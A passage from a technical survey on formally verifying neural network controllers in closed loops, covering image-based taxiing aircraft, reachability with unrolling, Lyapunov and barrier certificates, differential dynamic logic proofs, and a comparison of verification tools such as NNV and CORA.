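Following these links backwards from the runway's edge shows which cells might lead off it, and all other cells are safe. The proof covers every position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. An aircraft that starts with a heading error of up to 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 s. At each step, z can take any permitted value, so the proof also covers scenery that changes abruptly between readings.

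### States that the generator draws badly

The proof covers only images that G can generate. Katz and colleagues found that G often produced images with visible defects when z was near the edge of its range, so they reduced the range of each latent variable from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. This removed unrealistic images but could also have removed some realistic ones.

To check for missing images, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image that G can draw, where turning one black pixel white counts as a distance of 1. The check showed that a second generator drew only the gaps between centre-line dashes. A proof with that generator would have left out every image containing a dash.

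A short distance is still not a guarantee, because a network can respond differently to two similar images. The check also uses the generator's own training data, which came from a simulator and did not include other weather or times of day. A counterexample has the same weakness as a proof, because the camera may never record the images that lead to the failure.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) proposes training the generator to keep N(G(x)) close to N(h(x)) instead of matching the pixels, because the image affects the loop only through the controller's command. This focuses the generator's accuracy on what affects the plant, but ties the generator to one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller may have to retrain the generator too.

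### Composition and unrolling

The cell method is loose for two reasons. It computes the steering range separately from the state, which loses the dependency between them, and it rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) addresses both problems. *Composition* analyses the generator, controller and plant together over one control period. *Unrolling* joins several periods into one larger network and rounds to cells only at the end.

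For the aircraft, they first added the plant to the network as an extra layer. This failed because the verifier's first rough range for the steering angle extended beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent is unbounded. Instead, they used exact star sets for the network and a linear approximation with an error bound for the plant. From one starting cell, the original method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps, compared with 40 for composition and 25 for composition with two-step unrolling. The computed region where the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 383 with composition and 240 with unrolling added. Analysing all the cells took 51 machine-hours with single steps and 3,955 with two-step unrolling.

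Their second system is a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The plant has only two states, distance and speed, but the images have 32 × 32 pixels. One version uses convolutional networks for the generator and the controller, and the other also uses self-attention, the central operation of transformers. Cai and colleagues describe this as the first reachability analysis of a closed loop with such layers. They divided the state space into 10,000 cells and compared up to three unrolled steps.

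| Networks | Readings per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| With self-attention | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The zero in the first row comes from the rounding. Each cell is 0.6 m long, and a car moving at 0.3 m/s covers only 1.5 cm between readings. But if any part of the enclosure crosses into the next cell, the tool has to continue from that whole cell. The enclosure can therefore advance 0.6 m every 0.05 s, or 12 m/s, and eventually reaches the obstacle even from 60 m away. With fewer readings per second, the tool rounds less often, so it proves more cells safe even though the controller brakes slightly worse.

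These proofs cover little more than one image for each distance. The generator has four latent variables, which the appendix gives as draws from a standard normal distribution, but the verification restricts each to between −0.01 and 0.01. Only about four in a billion draws fall inside that box. Even so, the three-step analysis took 374 machine-hours for the convolutional version and 3,609 for the one with self-attention. Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges, sharper images and more states still need better methods, and that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

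ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found the same effect of the control period on the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. Their version of the cell method showed 90% of cells to be safe at one reading per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. To avoid the accumulated rounding, they modelled a controller that reacts continuously. In each region they replaced the generator and controller with a linear formula plus an error range, then used CORA to follow the plant. This approach showed 84% of cells to be safe.

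That figure is not yet proven, because the error ranges came from samples. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove the ranges with two network verifiers, the tools left about 80% of the cells undecided, even with a 12-hour limit for one of them. In a few other cells, the verifiers found errors about 5% larger than the range allowed. Widening all the ranges by 10% reduced the safe share only to 83%, but the verifiers again left most cells undecided.

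A more recent method, from *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), uses several techniques in turn to resolve each cell. It first simulates many starting states and latent values to look for a failure, then applies forward bounds, finer splitting, symbolic bounds and backward analysis. It takes its combination of open-loop and closed-loop methods from tools for controllers that read the state, including work by Akinwande and colleagues.

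### Bounding the error of the estimate

The aircraft's network estimates the state from an image, and the steering depends only on this estimate. If the estimate's error e has a known bound, a tool can ignore the camera and the image network and verify u = N(x + e) for every e within that bound, where N is now only the part of the controller that acts on the estimate.

The error enters the loop like the bounded sensor noise described earlier, where noise of up to 0.1 kept the enclosure at a half-width of 0.1. Noise of up to 0.2 would double it, so the verification result can depend on the error bound.

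Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this idea with a method that stores a number for each point on a grid of states instead of propagating sets. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure state, counted as negative inside the failure region. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l on the worst run that starts from x at time t, so a positive value means that no permitted sequence of errors leads to failure. At the final time V equals l. The solver then works backwards in short steps of length Δ:

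V(x, t − Δ) ≈ the smaller of l(x) and V(x, t) + Δ · min_e [∇V(x, t) · f(x, N(x + e))].

The term in square brackets is the rate at which V changes along the plant's motion, and the minimum is its value under the most harmful error. For simple control formulas, Lin and colleagues compute this minimum exactly. For a neural network, they use a verifier to find the range of commands over all permitted errors and then take the worst command in that range. The grid values are numerical approximations, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the solver's error.

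They tested the method on the taxiing aircraft with a different steering formula. They measured the estimation errors on simulated runway images and chose bounds that covered a given share of those errors. Starting from the centre line, the aircraft stayed on the runway for 20 s when the bounds covered up to 99.68% of the errors. When they covered 99.7%, the aircraft left the runway under the worst sequence of errors.

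The guarantee therefore assumes that the remaining errors, about three in a thousand, never occur. If the errors were independent and the aircraft took ten images per second, 47% of 20 s runs would contain at least one. A single large error may not be dangerous, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. New lighting or a dirty lens could also produce errors unlike any in the test set. However, the method is stricter than necessary in assuming that the error can jump to its most harmful value at every moment, since real errors usually change gradually with the scene.

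In a second test, a neural network controller steers a rover between obstacles in the dark. The rover's position error can grow by 0.1 m in each direction for every second that its headlights are off. Lin and colleagues used V to calculate how long the lights can safely stay off. For a related controller, they also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid point, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the grid method found.

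They also compared their method with NNV on a rover with one obstacle. Over horizons of 0.5 to 2.5 s, the region that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 to 3.2 times larger than the grid method's. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took about 27 s on a graphics processor. Part of the gap arises because NNV was set up to enclose its result in a box after every step. The grid method is limited to plants with few state variables, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of pieces in uniform splitting.

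### Controllers that solve an optimisation problem

Some controllers solve an optimisation problem at every reading. They predict the plant's motion over the next few steps, look for the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function, apply the first command, and start again at the next reading. There is often too little time to find the true optimum, so many use a fixed number of *gradient descent* steps, each of which changes the planned commands slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.

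Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, treat this search as a second, digital plant inside the loop. Its state z is the list of planned commands, and each gradient step is a jump,

z⁺ = z − α∇J(z, x),

where J is the cost and α the step size. After the last step, the physical plant moves under the first command in z. The proof therefore covers the commands that the search actually returns, even if they are far from optimal. Every search starts from z = 0, so the controller carries no memory between readings. A controller that reused its previous plan would have one.

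The method extends Verisig's Taylor models. During the search, the error intervals grow quickly because each step applies a long nonlinear formula to the previous step's result. When an interval becomes too large, the tool replaces it with a new variable and tracks that variable through later steps. Before computing the plant's motion, the tool turns these variables back into intervals, so the plant's polynomials contain only physical states.

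Le and colleagues tested two systems, each for 5 s at ten readings per second. The first is a planar quadrotor model with six states. Its controller plans four steps ahead and takes five gradient steps per reading, or 250 in total. The second is a cart that balances a pole. Its controller plans six steps ahead and takes eight gradient steps per reading, and the formula for one component of the gradient has more than 31,000 terms. Computing the enclosures took 4,237 s for the quadrotor and 19,570 s for the cart.

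The initial sets were tiny. The quadrotor started in a square with sides of 0.02 mm, and covering a 10 cm square with squares of that size would take 25 million runs. The cart's starting positions spanned 0.1 mm, and the pole started at a single angle.

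## Can safety be proved for unlimited time, and for which plants and controllers?

Most of the proofs described so far cover only a fixed period, such as 1 s for the pendulum and 7 s for the racing car. But some systems have no set running time. As Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, a cruise control system has to be safe however long the trip lasts.

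Step-by-step reachability can occasionally prove safety for unlimited time. If the enclosure at one reading lies inside the enclosure at an earlier one, every later state falls within sets the tool has already checked. With linear bounds, this happens after one step in the earlier one-state example, where the enclosure shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.75, 0.75]. The argument fails if the later enclosure is too wide to fit inside the earlier one in even one coordinate.

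A *certificate* makes it unnecessary to follow the runs. It is a function of the state with a property that every step preserves, so the property holds after any number of steps. The invariants used for recurrent controllers work similarly.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Let x⁺ = g(x) be the closed loop in discrete time, with the network inside g, and let x* be an *equilibrium*, a state at which the loop stays put. A *Lyapunov function* V gives each state a number, much like an energy. Li and colleagues state its conditions for a region S that no run leaves:

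- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

Every run that starts in S then converges to x*. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states whose runs converge to x*, so S is a proven part of it.

A *barrier function* B separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. In discrete time it must meet these conditions:

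- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

A run could reach an unsafe state only if B turned positive at some step, which the last condition rules out.

For example, take x⁺ = 0.5x + e, where e is an unknown error with |e| ≤ 0.25|x|. This covers the earlier plant x⁺ = x + 0.5u with any network whose command differs from −x by at most 0.5|x|. Let V = x². Since |x⁺| ≤ 0.75|x|, V falls to at most 0.5625 of its value at every step, so all runs converge to 0. At this rate, a run from [−1, 1] is within 0.1 of 0 after at most nine steps. If the unsafe states are those with |x| > 2, then B = x² − 1 is a barrier function for runs from [−1, 1].

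An error that does not shrink with the state prevents convergence, but the system can still be safe. If e can be as large as 0.1 at any state, V can increase when x is near zero. Li and colleagues give a weaker condition for this case, V(g(x, e)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(e), where ψ(e) is at most ν. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, a run that starts with V ≤ ρ keeps V ≤ ρ forever. In the example, (0.5x + e)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2e², so κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.02. The smallest permitted ρ is 0.04, so a run that starts within 0.2 of zero stays within 0.2 of zero.

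### Checking a condition over a whole region

The Lyapunov condition is an inequality between ordinary functions, so a network verifier can treat the plant, the controller and both copies of V as one computation graph. It can then bound V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) from above and split the region wherever the bound is positive.

Suppose g(x) = 0.5x, V = x² and κ = 0.1, so the verifier must show that 0.25x² − 0.9x² is never positive. If it bounds each term separately, then on [0.5, 1] the first term is at most 0.25 and the second is at least 0.225, which gives an upper bound of 0.025 on the difference. Splitting the interval at 0.75 gives negative upper bounds on both halves. Eight pieces are enough to prove the condition on [0.01, 1], but no finite number is enough on [0, 1], because any piece that contains zero has a positive upper bound. The verifier therefore has to allow a small tolerance or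 leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If it leaves out the neighbourhood, the proof shows only that runs get close to the equilibrium.

The region S causes another difficulty. Verifiers work on boxes, but V can fall while a run leaves the box. Consider a plant with two states,

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂,

and the function V = x₁² + 10x₂². From (0, 1) the next state is (2, 0.5). V falls from 10 to 6.5, but the run has left the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

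Li and colleagues therefore take S to be the part of the box where V is below a level ρ. At every state in the box, the verifier must show either that V(x) ≥ ρ, or that V falls as required and the next state is still in the box. In the example, this works for ρ up to about 1.5, at which S covers about a third of the box. Runs from the entire box converge, so most of the region of attraction remains unproved.

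### Continuous time and held commands

In continuous time, the condition on V bounds its rate of change along the plant's motion: ∇V(x) · f(x, N(x)) ≤ −κV(x). The verifier must therefore also bound the gradient of V, which it does by adding the chain rule to the computation graph. A barrier function B only has to decrease where B = 0, because a continuous path cannot become unsafe without crossing that surface. A discrete-time run can jump over the surface, so the discrete condition has to cover every state with B ≤ 0.

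These continuous-time conditions assume that the controller updates its command at every instant, and a certificate can fail if the real controller holds each command constant between readings. For the earlier plant dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x, V = x² always falls under continuous feedback but grows about sixfold per period if the controller holds each command for 1.5 s. The discrete-time conditions fit a sampled loop only if g describes the plant's motion over a full control period, and even then they do not cover the time between readings.

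### Barrier functions found from simulations

The next step is to find a suitable function. Tuncali and colleagues used simulations to find a candidate for a car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The car has two states, its distance d from the path and its heading error θ, with dd/dt = v sin θ and dθ/dt = −u, where v is the speed and u is the control input. It starts up to 1 unit from the path with a heading error of up to π/16 radians, about 11 degrees. It must never be more than 5 units from the path or almost at right angles to it.

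The method has four steps:

1. It simulates runs and uses a linear program to find a quadratic function W that is positive and falls along all of them.
2. It asks dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over real numbers, whether W fails to fall at any state between the starting set and the unsafe set.
3. If dReal returns such a state, the method simulates a run from it, adds the run to the data and fits W again.
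4. Otherwise, it looks for a level ℓ such that the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains every starting state and no unsafe one. dReal checks both conditions, and B = W − ℓ is the barrier function.

The networks had one hidden layer of tanh units. The table gives average total times over 30 repetitions for some of the sizes.

| Hidden neurons | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 32 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 300 | 746 |
| 500 | 643 |
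| 700 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 153 |

The times do not rise steadily with network size. Tuncali and colleagues attribute the slow cases to dReal, which uses heuristics to divide the region into boxes and can be slow in the worst case. The search itself took three rounds or fewer on average. The method assumes continuous feedback, which lets it prove safety for unlimited time for a controller with 1,000 tanh units, as many neurons as the largest networks in the competition. But the plant has only two states, and a quadratic function was enough for the proof.

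The verifier that Li and colleagues describe can replace dReal in such checks and accepts formulas written for dReal with only the import line changed. They argue that it scales much better because it bounds many boxes in parallel, although splitting still takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Their tutorial shows how to set up the checks but has no table comparing the two tools on the same certificates.

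### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

An engineer can prove once that a family of commands is safe, then show that each network only outputs commands from that family. This avoids searching for a separate certificate for each network. Teuber and colleagues take this approach in *differential dynamic logic*. Its programs combine assignments, tests, choices, loops and differential equations, so they can describe plants with guards and resets. The proofs do not need a closed-form solution of the differential equations.

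The braking car from the section on hybrid plants, with gap d, closing speed v and full braking at 4 m/s², can illustrate the method. While the car is closing in, it can still avoid a collision if

d > v²/8.

This condition serves as the invariant. The *control envelope* is the rule that says which commands preserve it. If the car holds an acceleration u for up to T seconds, it must still be able to stop closing in afterwards:

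d − vT − uT²/2 > (v + uT)²/8.

With T = 0.5 s and v = 6 m/s, the car may hold its speed if the gap is more than 7.5 m, but may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the gap is more than 9.375 m. Full braking is allowed whenever the invariant holds.

A logical proof shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The tool then only has to check, in open loop, that the network's output u = N(d, v) satisfies the envelope's inequality for every d and v that satisfy the invariant. It doesn't have to follow the plant through time, so no enclosure grows. The proof also covers sample-and-hold, since the model lets the plant run for any time up to T between commands.

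The inequality contains squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the polynomials between piecewise linear functions and pass the linear problems to an existing verifier. If that verifier finds a counterexample, a second solver checks it against the original polynomials. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear around the counterexample, so the solver's only unknowns are the network's few inputs. The combined method is complete for piecewise linear networks.

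On cruise control, the tool took 47 to 300 s to prove safety or list every region of counterexamples. The larger test used collision avoidance networks with 270 ReLU units each. These are not the competition's VerticalCAS networks. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from an earlier proof. They considered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 s until the aircraft meet, and left out the "clear of conflict" advisory.

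Of the eight networks, one for each remaining previous advisory, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed. Listing all their counterexamples took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 regions for each. Leaving the envelope does not by itself prove that a collision follows, but Teuber and colleagues also give concrete runs that end in one. In one run, the network's advisory switches from climb to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

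They describe earlier unlimited-time work as limited to 30 neurons in similar settings, although Tuncali and colleagues had verified a network with 1,000 neurons on their two-state car. The methods differ more in what the engineer must supply than in network size. With differential dynamic logic, the engineer must have a proven envelope and an invariant before checking the network. These exist for aircraft collision avoidance and car following because control engineers have studied those problems for years, but a new plant may have neither. The theory covers feedforward networks with most common activation functions, but the tool accepts only ReLU.

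### Stability conditions for controllers with memory

Lyapunov proofs handle controllers with memory more easily than step-by-step reachability does. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) combines the plant state x and the controller's hidden state ξ into one vector ζ and searches for a Lyapunov function V = ζᵀPζ, where P is a matrix.

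These methods replace each activation function with a *sector bound*, a pair of lines through the origin that enclose the function's graph. For w = tanh z, the output lies between 0 and z, so w(z − w) ≥ 0. If the Lyapunov function V falls for every w that satisfies these inequalities, it falls for the real network. For a linear plant, checking this reduces to a *linear matrix inequality*, the requirement that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The solver does not split the state space or follow time steps.

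Sector bounds can be loose far from the origin. Suppose x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh x, where the plant would diverge without the control term −tanh x. If |x| ≤ r, then tanh x lies between sx and x, where s = tanh(r)/r, so each step multiplies the state by at most 1.2 − s.

| Region | s | Largest factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 1 | 0.762 | 0.438 |
| \|x\| ≤ 2 | 0.482 | 0.718 |
| \|x\| ≤ 4 | 0.250 | 0.950 |

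A larger region gives a slower guaranteed rate, and no proof can cover states beyond about |x| = 5, where the command is too weak to bring the state back. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) involves a similar trade-off in the design of a feedback gain. Its conditions guarantee convergence from an ellipsoid of starting states, and the designer sets a weight to balance the ellipsoid's size against performance. In *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025) use matrix inequalities for a recurrent model of the plant, with a controller that needs no recurrent network. They enlarge the region of attraction by replacing a fixed feedback law with one that plans ahead.

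Gu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for every starting state. Their controller also has linear paths from measurement to command, which do not saturate as tanh does. Their method handles discrete-time linear plants whose state the controller observes only in part. It also handles nonlinear or partly unknown plants that can be written as a linear part plus a remainder with a known bound of a suitable kind, whereas reachability tools usually need the full equations.

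The method trains a controller rather than checking a finished one. After each training step, it changes the weights to the nearest ones that satisfy the matrix inequality. The tests covered six tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a car's lateral motion and regulating frequency in a 39-bus model of the New England power grid. With ordinary training, some runs diverged in every task except the car, which is stable without control. With the inequality enforced, the runs shown converged in all six tasks.

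The number of unknowns in the matrix inequality grows with the square of the controller's size, and solution time typically grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the controller multiplies the time by about 64. The inequality also proves only stability, which does not ensure that the system avoids an unsafe set. It limits the distance from the origin after k steps to √c · ρᵏ times the initial distance, where ρ here is the guaranteed convergence rate and c depends on P. If c is 100, the bound allows a run to reach nearly ten times its initial distance from the origin before it converges, and it may pass through an unsafe set on the way. To prove avoidance, the engineer would also have to show that an ellipsoid V ≤ ℓ containing the starting states does not intersect the unsafe set.

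### When the search finds no certificate

A failed search for a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe. The method of Tuncali and colleagues ends without a conclusion if the linear program has no solution or the search reaches its limit on attempts. The reason may be that it tries the wrong kind of function. The two-state plant above is stable, but V = x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 4.25 on the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), so this V fails where x₁² + 10x₂² succeeds. A counterexample to a certificate may also refute only that certificate. Reachability analysis can likewise fail on a safe system, but a tool that gets only as far as t = 6 s has still proved safety up to that time.

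One response is to train the controller and the certificate together to find a pair that passes the check. In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a program trains both, searches for states that violate the conditions, adds those states to the training data and repeats. Li and colleagues report that this method usually needs a specially designed starting point and can still produce networks that are hard to verify.

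They favour *certified training*, which adjusts the weights to improve the verifier's own bounds, as do the training methods described earlier for feedforward controllers. Here the program divides the region into boxes, tries to raise the lower bound on the certificate's margin wherever that bound is negative, and splits any box where the bound stays negative. On a planar quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

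Training the controller and its certificate together helps only if the engineer can change the controller, and a failed training run does not mean that no safe controller exists. For a network already in service, a certificate search can still end without an answer.

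## Which tool accepts which combination of plant and controller?

An engineer who wants to verify a particular system first needs a tool that can represent it. The table lists the plants and controllers that twelve tools accept. A letter after each plant class shows the kind of evidence for it:

- **B:** someone has published a benchmark run with this class, whatever the verdict.
- **D:** the entry rests on documentation alone.
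- **C:** the tool handled this class only with custom code or a change to its source.

"Held" means sample-and-hold. "Each step" means that the controller of a discrete-time plant computes a new command at every step. All the controllers are feedforward networks.

| Tool | Evidence from | Plants | Feedback | Activations | Latest sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 2020–2025, undated guide | Continuous: linear (B), nonlinear (B), hybrid (D). Discrete: linear (B), nonlinear (D) | Held | ReLU, clipping, sigmoid, tanh | 2025 competition |
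| CORA | 2026 | Continuous: linear (B), nonlinear (B). Discrete: nonlinear (B), several controllers (C) | Held | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Version 2026.1.0 |
| JuliaReach | 2026 | Continuous: linear (B), nonlinear (B). Discrete: several controllers (C) | Held | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | 2026 competition |
| CROWN-Reach | 2026 | Continuous: nonlinear (B). Discrete: linear (B), nonlinear (C) | Held | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | 2026 competition |
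| immrax | 2026 | Continuous: nonlinear (B). Discrete: nonlinear (B) | Continuous, or each step | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | 2026 competition |
| CLIPPER | 2026 | Discrete: linear (B), nonlinear (B) | Each step | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Published September 2026 |
| OVERTVerify, OvertPoly | 2022, 2026 | Discrete: nonlinear (B) | Each step | ReLU | Comparison runs in 2026 |
| POLAR | 2022 | Continuous: nonlinear (B) | Held | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | 2022 paper |
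| Verisig 2.0 | 2018–2021 | Continuous: nonlinear (B), hybrid (B) | Held | Sigmoid, tanh | Research extension in 2026 |
| ReachNN* | 2019–2020 | Continuous: nonlinear (B) | Held | Any Lipschitz-continuous function | 2020 paper |
| Sherlock | 2019 | Continuous: nonlinear (B) | Held | ReLU | 2019 paper |

Most entries for the four tools in the 2026 competition come from their developers' descriptions in the report by Sasaki and colleagues. The discrete-time entries come mainly from the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, and the plant classes for Verisig 2.0 come from papers on the first version. A tool for nonlinear plants can usually accept a linear plant even where the table has no separate entry, because linear plants are a special case of nonlinear ones.

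Tool choice is widest for a nonlinear, continuous-time plant with a sampled controller. Far fewer tools accept a plant with guards. Verisig does, but it requires a controller with sigmoid or tanh units. For a ReLU controller with such a plant, NNV's hybrid class is the only option listed, and the evidence for it comes from documentation. CORA can analyse hybrid automata and neural network controllers, but the evidence covers each separately, not the two combined.

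The last column is a rough guide to whether a tool is still maintained. NNV took part in the 2025 competition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) but not in the 2026 edition. This does not mean that its developers have abandoned it, and one of them, Taylor Johnson, co-wrote both competition reports.

Even a combination marked "B" may require changes to the tool's settings or code. Akinwande and colleagues used CORA's built-in class for nonlinear discrete-time plants for cruise control, but had to lower the limit on generators in its sets because the value in CORA's own competition script crashed the tool partway through. CROWN-Reach needed three patches. The main one replaced its differential equation solver with a single Euler step, and the others turned off its search for counterexamples and added missing configurations. Its developers had already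 run the discrete-time VerticalCAS benchmark, but Akinwande and colleagues describe it as the only competition tool in their comparison without a discrete-time mode.

Some tools also accept feedforward networks with more elaborate layers. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on the emergency braking car from the section on images, treating its convolutional image generator and controller as one network. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of the 3,868 previously undecided cells safe. But a simple calculation that ignores the network also proves 1,105 of these safe, because drag alone would slow the car enough without braking. Only the other 11 required bounds on the network, so the experiment shows that CLIPPER accepts such a controller but not that it analyses one well.

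DiffReach, a newer framework (Shen and Chou, 2026), supports continuous and discrete time. The plant and the controller can each be a formula or a neural network.

### NNV's five classes

NNV's documentation sets out the range of closed loops most clearly because it gives each combination its own class. The class names combine the type of plant with "NNCS", for neural network control system, and an initial "D" stands for discrete time:

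| Class | Plant | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| LinearNNCS | Linear, continuous | Four matrices |
| DLinearNNCS | Linear, discrete | Four matrices |
| NonlinearNNCS | Nonlinear, continuous | A function for dx/dt and an output matrix |
| DNonlinearNNCS | Nonlinear, discrete | A function for x⁺ and an output matrix |
| HybridANNCS | Hybrid automaton | The dynamics, with guards and jumps |

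A linear plant has four matrices, A, B, C and D, which appear in the equations dx/dt = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du. In discrete time, the next state x⁺ replaces dx/dt. The output y contains what the controller can measure. For a nonlinear plant, the user also gives the number of states and commands. In continuous time, the user adds the control period and the length of the solver's steps. The feedbackMap setting connects the plant's outputs to the controller's inputs.

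These definitions also have limits. The output of a nonlinear plant is y = Cx, so the controller can measure a weighted sum of states but not the sine of an angle. In NNV's guide, the continuous equation is f(x, u, t), which allows the plant to depend on time, but the guide's function template takes only x and u. Each class joins one plant to one controller. According to NNV's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, an emergency braking example with several networks needs a custom control loop in the verification script.

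### How the range grew

The feature table that Tran and colleagues published in 2020 lists linear and nonlinear plants, in discrete and continuous time, but no hybrid plants. Exact analysis of a closed loop required a linear plant in discrete time and a controller with ReLU or clipping units. Over-approximation also handled nonlinear plants, continuous time, and sigmoid and tanh units.

By 2023, NNV accepted hybrid automata as plants, as well as the learned plants described earlier. Its developers had also added support for recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope where an ordinary ReLU is flat. They moved all the network types into one class, but demonstrated recurrent networks only outside a control loop.

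The 2025 competition report describes the same split. It lists recurrent and convolutional networks among those NNV can analyse, and describes NNV as being combined with CORA and HyST, a model translator, to analyse closed loops with nonlinear plants. The current guide adds separate classes for all five kinds of plant, but the controller in its worked example still consists of fully connected layers with ReLU units. Since 2020, the range of networks that NNV can analyse on their own has grown more than the range of controllers demonstrated in a loop.

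### Rewriting a system to fit a tool

A system that does not match any class directly may still fit after a change of variables. The unicycle, for example, has an unknown error w in its acceleration, and a tool may have no place for such a term. If the error is constant during a run, the user can make it a fifth state:

dx₄/dt = u₁ + x₅ and dx₅/dt = 0, with x₅ starting in [−0.0001, 0.0001].

The original controller takes four states as input, so the user either leaves x₅ out of the output or sets its weights to zero in the network's first layer. The user handles the uncertain parameters described earlier in the same way.

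A set point, such as the speed a driver selects, is a constant input. NNV has a separate reference input for it, which takes a lower and an upper bound that are equal when the set point is fixed. In a tool without this input, an extra first layer of the network can supply the value. To cover every set speed from 28 to 32 m/s in one proof, the user can add a state r with dr/dt = 0 and an initial range of [28, 32].

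Scaling can become part of the network, as can the unicycle's offset of 20. The TORA controller with a tanh output needs an extra layer that multiplies the value after the tanh by 11 to produce the command. Docking's network file already includes linear layers that scale the inputs and commands, so every tool receives the same version.

Some measurements need extra states. CartPole's controller reads the sine and cosine of the pole's angle x₃, which an output of the form y = Cx cannot provide. The user can add s = sin x₃ and c = cos x₃ as states. With x₄ as the angular velocity, they follow

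ds/dt = c x₄ and dc/dt = −s x₄.

The output matrix can then select s and c. This is exact for a single run, but a box of initial values for s and c also contains pairs that do not correspond to any angle. A plant that depends on time needs only one extra state, a clock with derivative 1.

The way commands enter the plant can also rule out a tool. CLIPPER multiplies the commands by a fixed matrix, but in CartPole the command f also appears multiplied by cos x₃. The double pendulum's torques likewise have factors that depend on its angles. These two systems and VerticalCAS, which switches between networks, are the competition benchmarks missing from CLIPPER's evaluation. For CartPole, one remedy would be to extend the network to output both f and f cos x₃, so that the plant receives two commands through a fixed matrix. The part of the tool that bounds the network would then have to handle the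 product.

### Adaptive cruise control as tool input

The competition's cruise control benchmark shows what a user has to prepare. Its plant has six states, namely the position, velocity and acceleration of the lead car (x_l, v_l, a_l) and of the following car (x_e, v_e, a_e). Positions and velocities follow the usual rules, dx/dt = v and dv/dt = a. The accelerations respond to commands with a short lag:

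da_l/dt = −2a_l − 4 − 0.0001v_l²

da_e/dt = −2a_e + 2u − 0.0001v_e²

The term −4 comes from the lead car's braking command of −2, which the plant multiplies by 2. This command is the same in every run, so Akinwande and colleagues include it in the equation as a constant and leave the network's output u as the only command.

The extra first layer computes the network's five inputs from these states. Each row of the table gives the weights and offset for one input.

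| Controller input | x_l | v_l | a_l | x_e | v_e | a_e | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Time gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Following car's speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative speed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At the midpoint of the initial set, the lead car is at 100 m, driving at 32.1 m/s, and the following car is at 10.5 m, driving at 30.1 m/s. The network therefore receives (30, 1.4, 30.1, 89.5, 2.0). It doesn't receive either car's acceleration, so the lead car's braking affects its input only through the falling relative speed and the shrinking distance.

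In NNV, the last three rows without their offsets form the output matrix C, and the first two inputs are the reference. The competition lists the following car's speed first among the three measured quantities, whereas NNV's cruise control example puts it in the last row of C. If the order of the rows does not match the order of the network's inputs, the network receives a distance where it should receive a speed, and the tool would analyse the wrong loop without an error message.

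The user also has to supply:

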